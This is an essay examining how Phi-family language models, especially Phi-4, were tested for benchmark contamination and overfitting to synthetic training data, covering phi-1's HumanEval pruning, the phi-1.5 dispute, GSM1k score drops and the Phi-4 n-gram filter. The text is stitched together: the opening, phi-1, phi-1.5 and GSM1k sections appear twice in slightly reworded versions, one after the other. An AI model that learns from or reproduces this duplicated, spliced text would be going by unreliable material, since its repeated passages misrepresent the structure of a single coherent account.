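# How the Phi-4 technical report dealt with benchmark contamination and overfitting to synthetic data

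## Why earlier Phi models were suspected of overfitting to benchmarks

Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft Research described in a December 2024 technical report. It belongs to Phi, a family of small models whose developers hold that better training text can make up for much of what a model lacks in size. Much of that text is synthetic, meaning that another language model generated it. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report that synthetic data makes up the bulk of Phi-4's training data, and that the model beat its teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on benchmarks of competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

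When a small model outscores its teacher model, there is reason to look more closely at the benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Most benchmarks are on the public internet, where training data also come from. Contamination occurs when benchmark questions, or close versions of them, end up in a model's training data. Benchmark overfitting is the broader term for a model scoring higher on a benchmark than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, whatever the cause. Contamination is the obvious cause, but developers can also produce some overfitting without any leaked questions if they repeatedly choose the version of a model that scores best on a benchmark.

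Synthetic data raise a different concern, because developers choose the topics and format of what the teacher model writes. Suppose a benchmark asks for short Python functions, and the developers generate a million short Python exercises for training. Even if no exercise copies a test question, the model will have had more practice at the task than rivals trained on ordinary web pages. If that practice also helps with new questions of the same kind, the model hasn't overfit by the definition above. Its score would accurately reflect its ability to write short Python functions, but most readers would mistake it for a measure of programming ability in general. Removing copied questions from the training data doesn't solve this problem.

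One reason Abdin and colleagues give for using synthetic data is that it resembles the output they want from the model. A fact that appears only in web forums may not come up in a chat, so they rewrite it in the style of a chatbot's answer. This is a sensible way to train a chatbot, but it also brings the training text closer to the question-and-answer form of many benchmarks.

Suspicion that Phi models were overfitting to benchmarks dates back to about the start of the Phi family. The Phi-4 report addresses overfitting and contamination in its introduction, which describes an improved filter for benchmark questions, a test on mathematics contests held after data collection ended, and a private benchmark.

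### Phi-1 and its coding exercises

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, June 2023) introduced the first model, phi-1, which wrote little besides Python. It had 1.3 billion parameters, and its training data consisted of filtered code from the web and textbooks generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After this training, it solved 29% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems in which a model writes a function from a short description. Fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset) on CodeExercises, a set of about 880,000 exercises also generated by GPT-3.5, raised the score to 51%.

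Each of those exercises consisted of a function's description followed by its code, the same format HumanEval uses. Readers therefore had grounds for both worries. The paper plainly anticipated the first and devoted two sections to it.

"Textbooks Are All You Need" first applies the standard check, which looks for any run of 13 consecutive words (a 13-gram) that a benchmark question shares with a training item. Four HumanEval questions shared one with at least one exercise. The paper judges all four to be false positives, and the example it gives supports this. A HumanEval question and an exercise define the frequency of an integer in a list in the same words, but the question asks for the largest integer that occurs at least as often as its own value, while the exercise asks for a sum of squared frequencies. The check can also miss the same problem when it is worded differently, and the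 paper concludes that it is too coarse to find similar pieces of code.

In a second, more ambitious check, they compared exercises with HumanEval problems in two ways. One was the distance between numerical summaries of the code's meaning, produced by a small code model. The other was the overlap between syntax trees, which reflect the code's structure and ignore variable names. They deleted every exercise that came too close to a HumanEval problem, retrained phi-1 on the rest, and repeated this with increasingly loose definitions of "too close". The strictest definition removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises and the loosest removed 354,000, or 40%. The retrained models scored between 45.1% and 50.6%, against 50.6% for the original. StarCoder, an open code model about twelve times as large, scored 41.5% with a helpful prompt.

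The authors took this as proof that contamination, even loosely understood, did not explain phi-1's performance. Their results also split HumanEval into problems with and without a close match among the original exercises, and the split complicates the story. With the lightest pruning it looks like this:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained on pruned data | StarCoder, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
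| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without a close match | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Overall, phi-1 solved 83 problems and StarCoder solved 68. On the 93 problems without a close match, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder 27, so phi-1's entire lead came from problems that resembled its training exercises. But StarCoder, which never saw CodeExercises, also did far better on the 71 problems with close matches than on the rest, which suggests that these are easier or more common tasks. After retraining without the close matches, phi-1 still solved 53 of the 71, against StarCoder's 41, so near-copies account for only a small part of the lead.

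The result after the heaviest pruning supports the paper less well. The retrained model solved 74 problems to StarCoder's 68, which the paper calls a large margin, but chance could easily produce a lead of six on a test of this length. Part of the decline in the model's score may just reflect having 40% fewer exercises to learn from. The remaining exercises also still had HumanEval's format, so the experiment tests the effect of leaked questions but hardly tests the effect of data made to suit the benchmark.

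Gunasekar and colleagues also tested phi-1 on new, less familiar problems, which are more informative. A separate team with no access to the exercises or the final model wrote 50 problems in HumanEval's format that were unlikely to appear in real code or coding exercises. One asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small values and then removes duplicates. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. On HumanEval, phi-1 had scored 51%, and StarCoder had scored 34% without the helpful prompt.

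The sixteen-point drop in phi-1's lead is hard to interpret because the two tests were scored differently. HumanEval runs the code and marks it right or wrong, whereas GPT-4 graded solutions to the new problems from 0 to 10, with credit for nearly correct logic. A model that often comes close but fails would score higher under the new grading. All the models in the comparison that had not trained on CodeExercises scored 6 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval, while phi-1 gained one point and phi-1-small, a 350-million-parameter version, gained none. Inflated HumanEval scores would produce that pattern, but partial credit might too.

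"Textbooks Are All You Need", the phi-1 paper, says that the new problems give the same ranking as HumanEval and that phi-1 again scored "significantly higher than StarCoder". Its table gives little support to either claim. Phi-1 led StarCoder by a single point on 50 problems, and the ranking did change. Phi-1-small beat StarCoder by 45% to 34% on HumanEval but lost to it by 45% to 51% on the new problems. The same table contains stronger evidence in phi-1's favor. Fine-tuning on the exercises raised the model's score from 37% to 52% on problems that could not have leaked, a gain of 15 points, compared with 22 on HumanEval. The exercises did improve phi-1's coding ability, but HumanEval probably overstated it.

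### The dispute over phi-1.5

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, September 2023) extended the recipe from Python to general language. Its model, phi-1.5, was the same size as phi-1 and was trained on the same sources plus new synthetic text. According to the abstract, phi-1.5 has many of the traits of much larger models, including step-by-step reasoning.

Soon after phi-1.5 was released, the researcher Susan Zhang argued on Twitter that it had been trained on the benchmarks. She posted math problems that the model solved correctly when they were laid out as in the benchmark, but got wrong when the layout changed slightly. She reasoned that a model that understood the problems would solve them in either layout. The model's developers responded, but the training data would have been better evidence, and critics called on Microsoft to release it.

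Zhang's examples show that the model was brittle, but it is less clear whether they show memorization. Three months earlier, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft had reported that phi-1 handled changes of style and grammatical mistakes in prompts poorly, which they attributed to the uniform language of its training data. A model trained on text in one style might fail on an unfamiliar layout even if it had never seen a test question. One would have to keep the layout and change the problem to tell the two explanations apart.

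Phi-1.5 also drew a subtler criticism, which applied even if no benchmark questions had leaked into its training data. Microsoft's researchers seeded the new synthetic text with 20,000 topics they had chosen, but did not publish the list. The phi-1.5 technical report says that creating such data takes strategic topic selection and an understanding of gaps in the model's knowledge. Benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge also draw on particular topics, and anyone who knows which ones can generate text about them, perhaps without meaning to prepare the model for the test. If so, comparing the model with one trained on general web text is unfair.

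There was some sign that phi-1.5's strengths were uneven. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. Across the domains of the Pile, a large collection of mostly human-written text, phi-1.5's perplexity averaged 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model of about the same size, and 3.5 times that of Meta's larger Llama 2 7B. It did comparably well only on text from Stack Exchange and GitHub, which are close to its training data. A model trained mostly on synthetic text can be expected to predict human text poorly, but these figures suggest that a given benchmark score implied less about phi-1.5's general command of language than the same score would for an ordinary model. They are not evidence that benchmark questions leaked into its training data.

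Researchers in this circle openly modelled synthetic data on a test. Three researchers who worked on phi-1.5 also worked on *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, December 2023), which introduced a dataset of 12.3 million synthetic school mathematics problems. The aim, given in the paper's full title, was to score above 80% on the benchmark GSM8k with a small model. That doesn't tell us what went into phi-1.5, but it makes the suspicion less far-fetched.

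*Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (Schaeffer, 2023) mocked the approach with "phi-CTNL" (pronounced "fictional"), a tiny model that earns perfect scores because its carefully chosen training data consists of the benchmarks themselves. Sean Goedecke made a similar criticism in a later blog post. He offers no measurements, but argues from incentives that anyone who trains on synthetic data would be foolish not to make some of it match the problems in popular benchmarks, and that such models should be expected to do worse elsewhere.

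### Old questions against new ones

In 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published the measurement that the dispute over phi-1.5 had lacked. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k. (The lead author is Hugh Zhang, not Susan Zhang.) The team kept the new problems private and compared dozens of models' scores on the two sets. A model should do about equally well on both if it had learned to solve such problems, but worse on GSM1k if it had partly memorized GSM8k.

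The comparison depends on the new problems being as hard as the old ones. Human annotators, who were not allowed to use language models, saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. The mix of step counts followed GSM8k's. Reviewers checked each problem, other annotators solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed. Because models have trouble with large numbers, the team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. Of the 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 remained.

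Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8k. In the first, nineteen annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In the second, fourteen other annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may even be slightly easier. The third check, on models that predate GSM8k, is weak evidence because the largest GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set, too few to reveal a difference. The two human checks make it hard to attribute a drop of several points on GSM1k to harder problems.

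The Phi models' scores dropped. In the table, "4k" and "128k" mark versions of Phi-3 that accept shorter and longer inputs. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8k's training questions, while the alternative uses examples from elsewhere, with answers worded differently. Scores are percentages and drops are in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, alternative prompt |
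|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini 4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini 128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium 4k | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |

All six models lost points with the standard prompt, and Zhang and colleagues called Phi systematically overfit more because of this consistency than because of any single figure. The individual figures are less reliable. Phi-1.5 loses five points under either prompt, but the two 128k versions of Phi-3 swap order when the prompt changes, and the two smallest drops under the standard prompt could be due to chance. For Phi-3, I would not rely on any figure more exact than "a few points".

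## Why earlier Phi models were suspected of overfitting to benchmarks

Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter language model from Microsoft Research. It belongs to Phi, a family of small models whose developers hold that better training text can achieve much of what usually requires a larger model. Much of that text is synthetic, meaning that another language model generated it. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024) states that synthetic data make up the bulk of Phi-4's training data, and that the model beat its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on benchmarks of competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

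When a small model outscores its teacher, the tests deserve a closer look. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Many benchmarks are on the public internet, where much training data also comes from, so benchmark questions or close versions of them can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. A model overfits a benchmark if it scores higher there than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, whatever the cause. Contamination is the obvious cause, but developers can also produce some overfitting by repeatedly choosing the version of a model that scores best on a benchmark, even if no questions have leaked.

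Synthetic data raise a separate concern that removing copied test questions from the training data doesn't address, because developers choose what the teacher model writes about and in what form. Suppose a benchmark asks for short Python functions, and the developers generate a million short Python exercises. Even if none of the exercises copy a test question, the model will have had more practice at this kind of task than rivals trained on ordinary web pages. If the practice carries over to new questions of the same kind, this isn't overfitting by the definition above. The score would accurately reflect the model's ability to write short Python functions, but it would mislead the many readers who take it as a measure of programming ability in general.

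Abdin and colleagues say they use synthetic data partly because it resembles the output they want from the model. A model may not recall a fact in a chat if that fact appears only in web forums, so they favour rewriting it in the style of a chatbot's answer. This is a sensible way to train a chatbot, but it also brings the training text closer to the question-and-answer form of many benchmarks.

Phi models had been suspected of overfitting to benchmarks since around the time the first one was released. The Phi-4 report addresses overfitting and contamination in its introduction, where it describes an improved filter for benchmark questions, a test on math contests held after data collection had ended, and a private benchmark.

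### Phi-1 and its coding exercises

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first Phi model, phi-1, in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (June 2023). It had 1.3 billion parameters and specialized in Python. They first trained it on filtered code from the web and on textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, after which it solved 29% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems in which a model writes a function from a short description. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further, on a smaller dataset) on CodeExercises, about 880,000 exercises also written by GPT-3.5, and its score rose to 51%.

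Each of those exercises gave a function's description followed by its code, the same format HumanEval uses. The authors plainly expected readers to suspect that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, since two sections of the paper address this.

Gunasekar and colleagues ran the standard check, which looks for any run of 13 consecutive words (a 13-gram) that a benchmark question shares with a training item. Four HumanEval questions shared one with at least one exercise. They judged all four to be false positives, and the example they print supports this. A HumanEval question and an exercise define the frequency of an integer in a list in the same words, but the question is to find the largest integer that occurs at least as often as its own value, while the exercise is to compute a sum of squared frequencies. The check can also miss a problem that has been reworded, and they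 concluded that it was too coarse to find similar pieces of code.

"Textbooks Are All You Need", the phi-1 paper, tested for contamination by removing training exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retraining phi-1 on the rest. It measured similarity in meaning by the distance between numerical summaries of the code, produced by a small code model, and similarity in structure by the overlap between syntax trees, ignoring variable names. It repeated the test with progressively looser definitions of similarity. The strictest removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, and the loosest removed 354,000, or 40%. The retrained models scored between 45.1% and 50.6% on HumanEval, compared with 50.6% for the original. StarCoder, an open code model about twelve times as large, scored 41.5% with a helpful prompt.

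The authors took this as confirmation that contamination, even loosely understood, did not explain phi-1's performance. Their results also split HumanEval into problems with and without a close match among the original exercises, and the split complicates the story. With the lightest pruning it looks like this:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained on pruned data | StarCoder, prompted |
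|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without a close match | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Overall, phi-1 solved 83 problems and StarCoder 68. On the 93 problems without a close match in phi-1's exercises, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder 27, so phi-1's entire lead came from the 71 problems that resembled those exercises. StarCoder never trained on CodeExercises but also did far better on these 71, which suggests that they are simply easier or more common tasks and that the resemblance explains only part of phi-1's success on them. When phi-1 was retrained without the close matches, it still solved 53 of the 71 to StarCoder's 41, so its lead did not depend on the closest copies.

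The result after the heaviest pruning supports the paper's case less well. The retrained model solved 74 problems and StarCoder solved 68. The paper calls this a large margin, but chance could easily produce a six-problem lead on a test of this length. Part of the decline from the score before pruning may reflect having 40% fewer exercises to learn from. Every remaining exercise still had HumanEval's format, so the experiment helps show whether leaked questions raised the score, but hardly helps show whether data made to suit the test did.

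Unfamiliar problems are more informative for detecting overfitting, so a separate team at Microsoft, with no access to the training exercises or the final model, wrote 50 of them. They kept HumanEval's format but chose contents unlikely to appear in real code or coding exercises. One problem is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small values and removes duplicates. Phi-1 scored 52% on the new problems and StarCoder 51%. On HumanEval, phi-1 had scored 51% and StarCoder, without the helpful prompt, 34%.

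Phi-1's lead was sixteen points smaller on the new problems than on HumanEval, but this may be partly because the two tests were scored differently. HumanEval runs the code and marks it right or wrong, whereas GPT-4 graded the new problems from 0 to 10 and gave credit for nearly correct logic. A model that often writes nearly correct code that fails would therefore score higher under GPT-4's grading. All the models in the comparison that had not trained on CodeExercises scored 6 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval, while phi-1 gained one point and phi-1-small, a version with 350 million parameters, gained none. Inflated HumanEval scores for the two phi models would produce that pattern, but partial credit might too.

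The results table in "Textbooks Are All You Need" is hard to reconcile with the paper's claims that the new problems give the same ranking as HumanEval and that phi-1 again scored "significantly higher than StarCoder". Phi-1 led StarCoder by a single point on the 50 new problems, and the ranking did change. Phi-1-small beat StarCoder by 45% to 34% on HumanEval but lost to it by 45% to 51% on the new problems. The same table contains better evidence for phi-1. Fine-tuning on the exercises raised the model's score from 37% to 52% on problems that could not have leaked, a gain of 15 points, compared with 22 on HumanEval. The exercises therefore did improve phi-1's coding ability, though its HumanEval score may well overstate that ability.

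### The dispute over phi-1.5

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, September 2023) extended the phi-1 approach from Python to general language. Its model, phi-1.5, was the same size as phi-1 and was trained on the same sources plus new synthetic text. According to the abstract, phi-1.5 has many of the traits of much larger models, including step-by-step reasoning.

The researcher Susan Zhang soon suggested on Twitter that phi-1.5 had been trained on benchmark questions. She posted math problems that the model solved correctly when they were formatted like the benchmark's but got wrong when the formatting changed slightly. She took this as a sign of memorization rather than understanding. The model's developers responded, but the training data would have been better evidence, and Microsoft faced calls to release it.

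Her examples show that the model was brittle, but it is less clear whether they show memorization. Three months earlier, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft itself had reported that phi-1 coped badly with changes of style and grammatical mistakes in a prompt, and they blamed the uniform language of its training data. A model trained on text in one style might therefore fail on an unfamiliar layout even if it had never seen the test questions. Telling the two explanations apart would require keeping the layout and changing the problem.

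A subtler criticism of phi-1.5 applies even if no benchmark questions leaked into its training data. Its developers seeded the new synthetic text with 20,000 topics they had chosen themselves. The phi-1.5 technical report states that such work requires strategic topic selection and an understanding of gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't explain how they chose the topics. Benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge also draw on particular topics, and anyone who knows which ones can generate text about them, perhaps without quite meaning to prepare for the test. Comparing the resulting model with one trained on general web text is then unfair.

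Some evidence suggested that phi-1.5's strengths were lopsided in this way. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. Across the domains of the Pile, a large collection of mostly human-written text, phi-1.5's perplexity averaged 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model of about the same size, and 3.5 times that of Meta's larger Llama 2 7B. OPT-1.3B did clearly better in every domain except Stack Exchange and GitHub. A model trained largely on synthetic text should be expected to predict human text poorly, and these figures are not evidence that benchmark questions leaked into the training data. They do suggest that a given benchmark score implied less about phi-1.5's general command of language than the same score would for an ordinary model.

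Researchers in this circle openly made data modeled on a test. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), released in December 2023, introduced a dataset of 12.3 million synthetic school mathematics problems, and three of phi-1.5's authors worked on it. The aim, given in the paper's full title, was to score above 80% on the benchmark GSM8k with small models. This doesn't show what phi-1.5 was trained on, but it makes the suspicion less far-fetched.

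In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, Schaeffer (2023) mocked the Phi approach with "phi-CTNL" (pronounced "fictional"), a tiny model that gets perfect scores because its carefully chosen training data are the benchmarks themselves. Sean Goedecke argues in a later blog post that anyone who trains on synthetic data would be foolish not to make some of it match the problems in popular benchmarks, and that we should expect such models to do worse elsewhere. His argument is based on incentives and needs measurements to support it.

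### Old questions against new ones

In 2024 a team at Scale AI ran the kind of test that had been missing from the dispute over phi-1.5, using new problems in the style of an existing benchmark. The benchmark was GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems requiring only basic arithmetic, which OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them unpublished. They then compared dozens of models' scores on the two sets. A model that had partly memorized GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k, while one that had learned to solve such problems should do about equally well on both.

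The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as those in GSM8k, so the team tried to match their difficulty. Human annotators, who were not allowed to use language models, saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one with that number. The mix of step counts followed GSM8k's. Reviewers checked each problem, other annotators solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers disagreed. Because models have trouble with large numbers, the team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k as closely as possible. Of the 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 remained.

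They then tested how well GSM1k matched GSM8k. Nineteen annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may even be slightly easier. A further check, on models that predate GSM8k, is weaker evidence because the largest GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set, too few to show a gap. Still, the human checks make it hard to attribute a drop of several points on GSM1k to harder problems.

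The Phi models' scores did drop. In the table, "4k" and "128k" mark versions of Phi-3 that accept shorter and longer inputs. The standard prompt shows the model five worked examples from GSM8k's training questions, while the alternative prompt takes its examples from elsewhere and words the answers differently. The two score columns give percentages under the standard prompt, and the drops are in percentage points.

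| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini 4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini 128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium 4k | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |

All six models' scores dropped with the standard prompt, and Zhang and colleagues trust such a pattern across a model family more than any single figure. The individual figures are less reliable. Phi-1.5 loses five points under either prompt, but the two 128k versions of Phi-3 swap places when the prompt changes, and the two smallest drops under the standard prompt could be due to chance. For Phi-3, the results support only a rough estimate of a few points.

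Other companies' models also lost points. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2, about as much as Phi-2, and the Chinese model Yi-6B-Chat lost 8, the most of any model. GPT-4o lost almost nothing, and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new problems. People still cite higher figures from the paper's first version, in which Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points, and of almost 10 for Phi-3. For the revised version, they let models write longer answers after noticing that the original limit cut some answers off mid-reasoning.

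These models could still solve problems whose answers they had not memorized. Phi-2 solved just over half of the new problems, not far behind Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Microsoft's *Phi-2* announcement used GSM8k as the mathematics task in a chart showing the model ahead of phi-1.5. Phi-2's lead was 24 points on GSM8k and 23 points on the new problems.

The cause of the drops is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they compared each model's per-character log-probability for GSM8k's test questions with the size of its drop. Models that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose (they report a figure of 0.36, in one place as a rank correlation and in another as its square). Memorization therefore probably explains only part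 of the overfitting. Math-Shepherd, for example, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its makers had used synthetic data to train a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this reward model passed on correct lines of reasoning even if the questions themselves never appeared in the data. They add that collecting training data that resemble a benchmark, or choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark score, could have a similar effect. Contamination also does not always lead to a large drop, since the open Llemma models had trained on a handful of GSM8k questions and showed hardly any.

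GSM1k's problems copy the style and difficulty of GSM8k, so training on millions of synthetic problems in that style, such as those in TinyGSM, could raise a model's scores on both sets by similar amounts. The gap between the two scores would then stay small even as the model became specialized in school word problems, a limitation that matters for Phi in particular. The 6-point drop is therefore a fair estimate of how far Phi-2 overfitted GSM8k, but it does not measure how far Phi-2's developers had prepared the model for tests of that type.

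Later results from GSM-Symbolic are consistent with those from GSM1k but add little about Phi. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 GSM8k questions into templates and generates 50 versions of each. According to the blog post *towards more rigorous evaluations*, the models tested included Phi, Gemma, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's models, and performance was lower on the new versions than on the original questions, which suggested possible contamination. Because performance fell across so many model families, the result isn't specific to Phi. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, a problem Scale AI's team had tried to avoid by matching the sizes of the answers.

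## How the filter removed benchmark questions from the training data, and what it could miss

Scale AI tested the Phi models after Microsoft released them. Developers can address contamination earlier by searching the training data for benchmark questions and removing any matches. Abdin and colleagues say they improved this step, known as decontamination, "to ensure no unfair influence on evaluation results". Whether it could ensure this depends on the training data, because a search for matching words works much better on copied text than on text a model has rewritten.

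Pretraining, the long first stage of training, covered about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as academic papers and books | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

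Web rewrites are web pages that a model has reworded, so they are synthetic too, and the code category mixes synthetic and ordinary code. More than half of the training text therefore came from a language model. Pretraining also made more passes over the synthetic data, so a test question that got into it would have appeared about 14 times, compared with about once for a question on an ordinary web page.

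### How a test question could get in

Benchmark questions could enter the training data most directly through collections of questions. Abdin and colleagues gathered tens of millions of problems and solutions from public websites and existing datasets, and found that these "organic" questions helped the model substantially more than synthetic ones. Benchmark makers draw on the same websites. MMLU, for example, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, contains many questions from the web, and versions of some test sets circulate on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The team therefore decontaminated all the collected questions.

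Test questions could also enter the training data through seeds, the passages or questions from which a model generates synthetic data. The team built 50 types of synthetic dataset from seeds. In some, a model turned web passages into exercises or discussions. In others, it took existing code and wrote a task description that the code would solve. If that code was a published solution to a HumanEval problem, the model could produce a reworded version of the problem.

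Contamination from the teacher model's memory is harder to guard against. A model that writes training problems may have memorized public ones and may reproduce them, even if nobody shows it a test question. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this indirect contamination in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. It seems to have done little harm in their project, where the main training method raised scores by 5.7 points on a private benchmark and by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources. But the risk applies to any model trained with a teacher, and cleaning the seeds does not reduce it.

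### The filter step by step

The Phi-4 technical report describes the filter's algorithm in an appendix. The algorithm compares each training item with the benchmark questions. The report's examples suggest that it ignores punctuation and capital letters, so "1.8 kg" would count as three words.

The filter first applies the phi-1 team's check for shared 13-grams. A single match marks the item as contaminated, unless the 13-gram is on a list of allowed phrases. The list is needed because unrelated multiple-choice questions often have the same answer options, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii". The Phi-4 team compiled it from 13-grams that were common in "the Wiki and train set", presumably Wikipedia and the training data. The Phi-4 Technical Report doesn't specify how common a phrase had to be, so if many websites had copied a benchmark question, parts of it might have ended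 up on the list.

A full copy of such a question would still fail the next check, which has no exceptions. For each item that passes the 13-gram search, the algorithm counts the 7-grams it shares with each benchmark question and calculates:

overlap ratio = (7-grams in both texts) ÷ (7-grams in whichever text has fewer)

Dividing by the smaller 7-gram count helps the filter detect a short question in a long document. If a 5,000-word page contains a complete 40-word question, the shared 7-grams are a tiny fraction of the page's 7-grams but all of the question's, so the ratio is 1.

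The algorithm then takes the item's highest ratio across the benchmark questions and compares it with two thresholds. It labels the item contaminated if the ratio reaches the upper threshold, "partially contaminated" if it falls between the two, and clean otherwise. The team published neither threshold and didn't say whether they kept the partially contaminated items.

The Phi-4 technical report illustrates the filter with a problem about oarsmen from a public set of math word problems. The average weight of a crew rises by 1.8 kg when a 71 kg man replaces a 53 kg man, and the problem is to find the number of oarsmen. A question in AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions, describes the same event, but the number of oarsmen is given as 10 and the unknown is the new man's weight. The texts share a run of 21 words, from "is increased by 1.8 kg" to "replaced by a new man". That run contains nine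 13-grams, which is enough for the filter to reject the training item. It also contains fifteen 7-grams, for which the report gives a ratio of 0.39, or 15/38. (The printed training item seems to have 37 7-grams rather than 38, a trivial difference.) Because the 13-gram match was sufficient for rejection, the thresholds can't be inferred from this ratio.

The filter correctly removed this item. It asks a different question from the AGIEval one, but it states the new man's weight, which is the answer to the AGIEval question.

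The same method solves this invented problem, which is not from the Phi-4 report: "A dance troupe has eight members. After a dancer weighing 61 kg leaves and another joins, the mean weight goes up by 1.5 kg. What does the newcomer weigh?" As in the AGIEval question, the answer is the number of people times the rise in the average, plus the weight of the person who left, which here is 73 kg. The two texts share no 7-gram, so their overlap ratio is zero and the filter passes the invented problem as clean. It would still pass with the AGIEval question's numbers, because the longest shared run would be "by 1.8 kg", which counts as four words. The model would then train on a reworded test question with the same answer, 71 kg.

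### Which benchmarks it covered

The filter covered 20 benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, GSM8k, HumanEval, MBPP, ArenaHard, MT-Bench, AGIEval, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA, MedQA, the team's own PhiBench, and one listed only as "mcphi".

That list leaves out DROP, MGSM, SimpleQA, IFEval and LiveBench, five of the 13 benchmarks in the team's main results table. It also leaves out HumanEval+, but that benchmark reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests. MGSM consists of GSM8k problems translated into other languages, which a filter that matches English wording would miss.

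I doubt that these gaps raised Phi-4's scores. On the five missing benchmarks, it trailed Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, a model of the same size, on three and led by one point on the other two. On the remaining eight, it led by about 4 to 13 points. If leaked questions had got through the gaps, I would expect the opposite pattern. A skeptic could reply that Phi-4 did best on the benchmarks its developers were watching most closely. The benchmarks also measure different abilities (SimpleQA, for example, has questions about obscure facts, which small models rarely answer correctly), so the comparison is weak evidence for either view.

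More seriously, Abdin and colleagues don't say how much text the filter removed, or whether they ran it on web passages and code before a model rewrote them, afterwards, or both. The order matters because filtering beforehand keeps a copied test question from becoming a seed, but the teacher could still reproduce one from memory. Filtering afterwards can catch the teacher's close copies, but it may miss a question from the seeds that the teacher has reworded. They also don't say whether they filtered the prompts for the later stages of training, though some of those prompts came from public datasets.

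### What happens when test questions are reworded

The Phi-4 technical report acknowledges the filter's main weakness, which is that n-gram methods "are not effective against all scenarios, including rephrasing", and says this leaves some uncertainty about how well the model generalizes. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of "no unfair influence", especially since the Phi-4 pipeline rephrases text on a huge scale.

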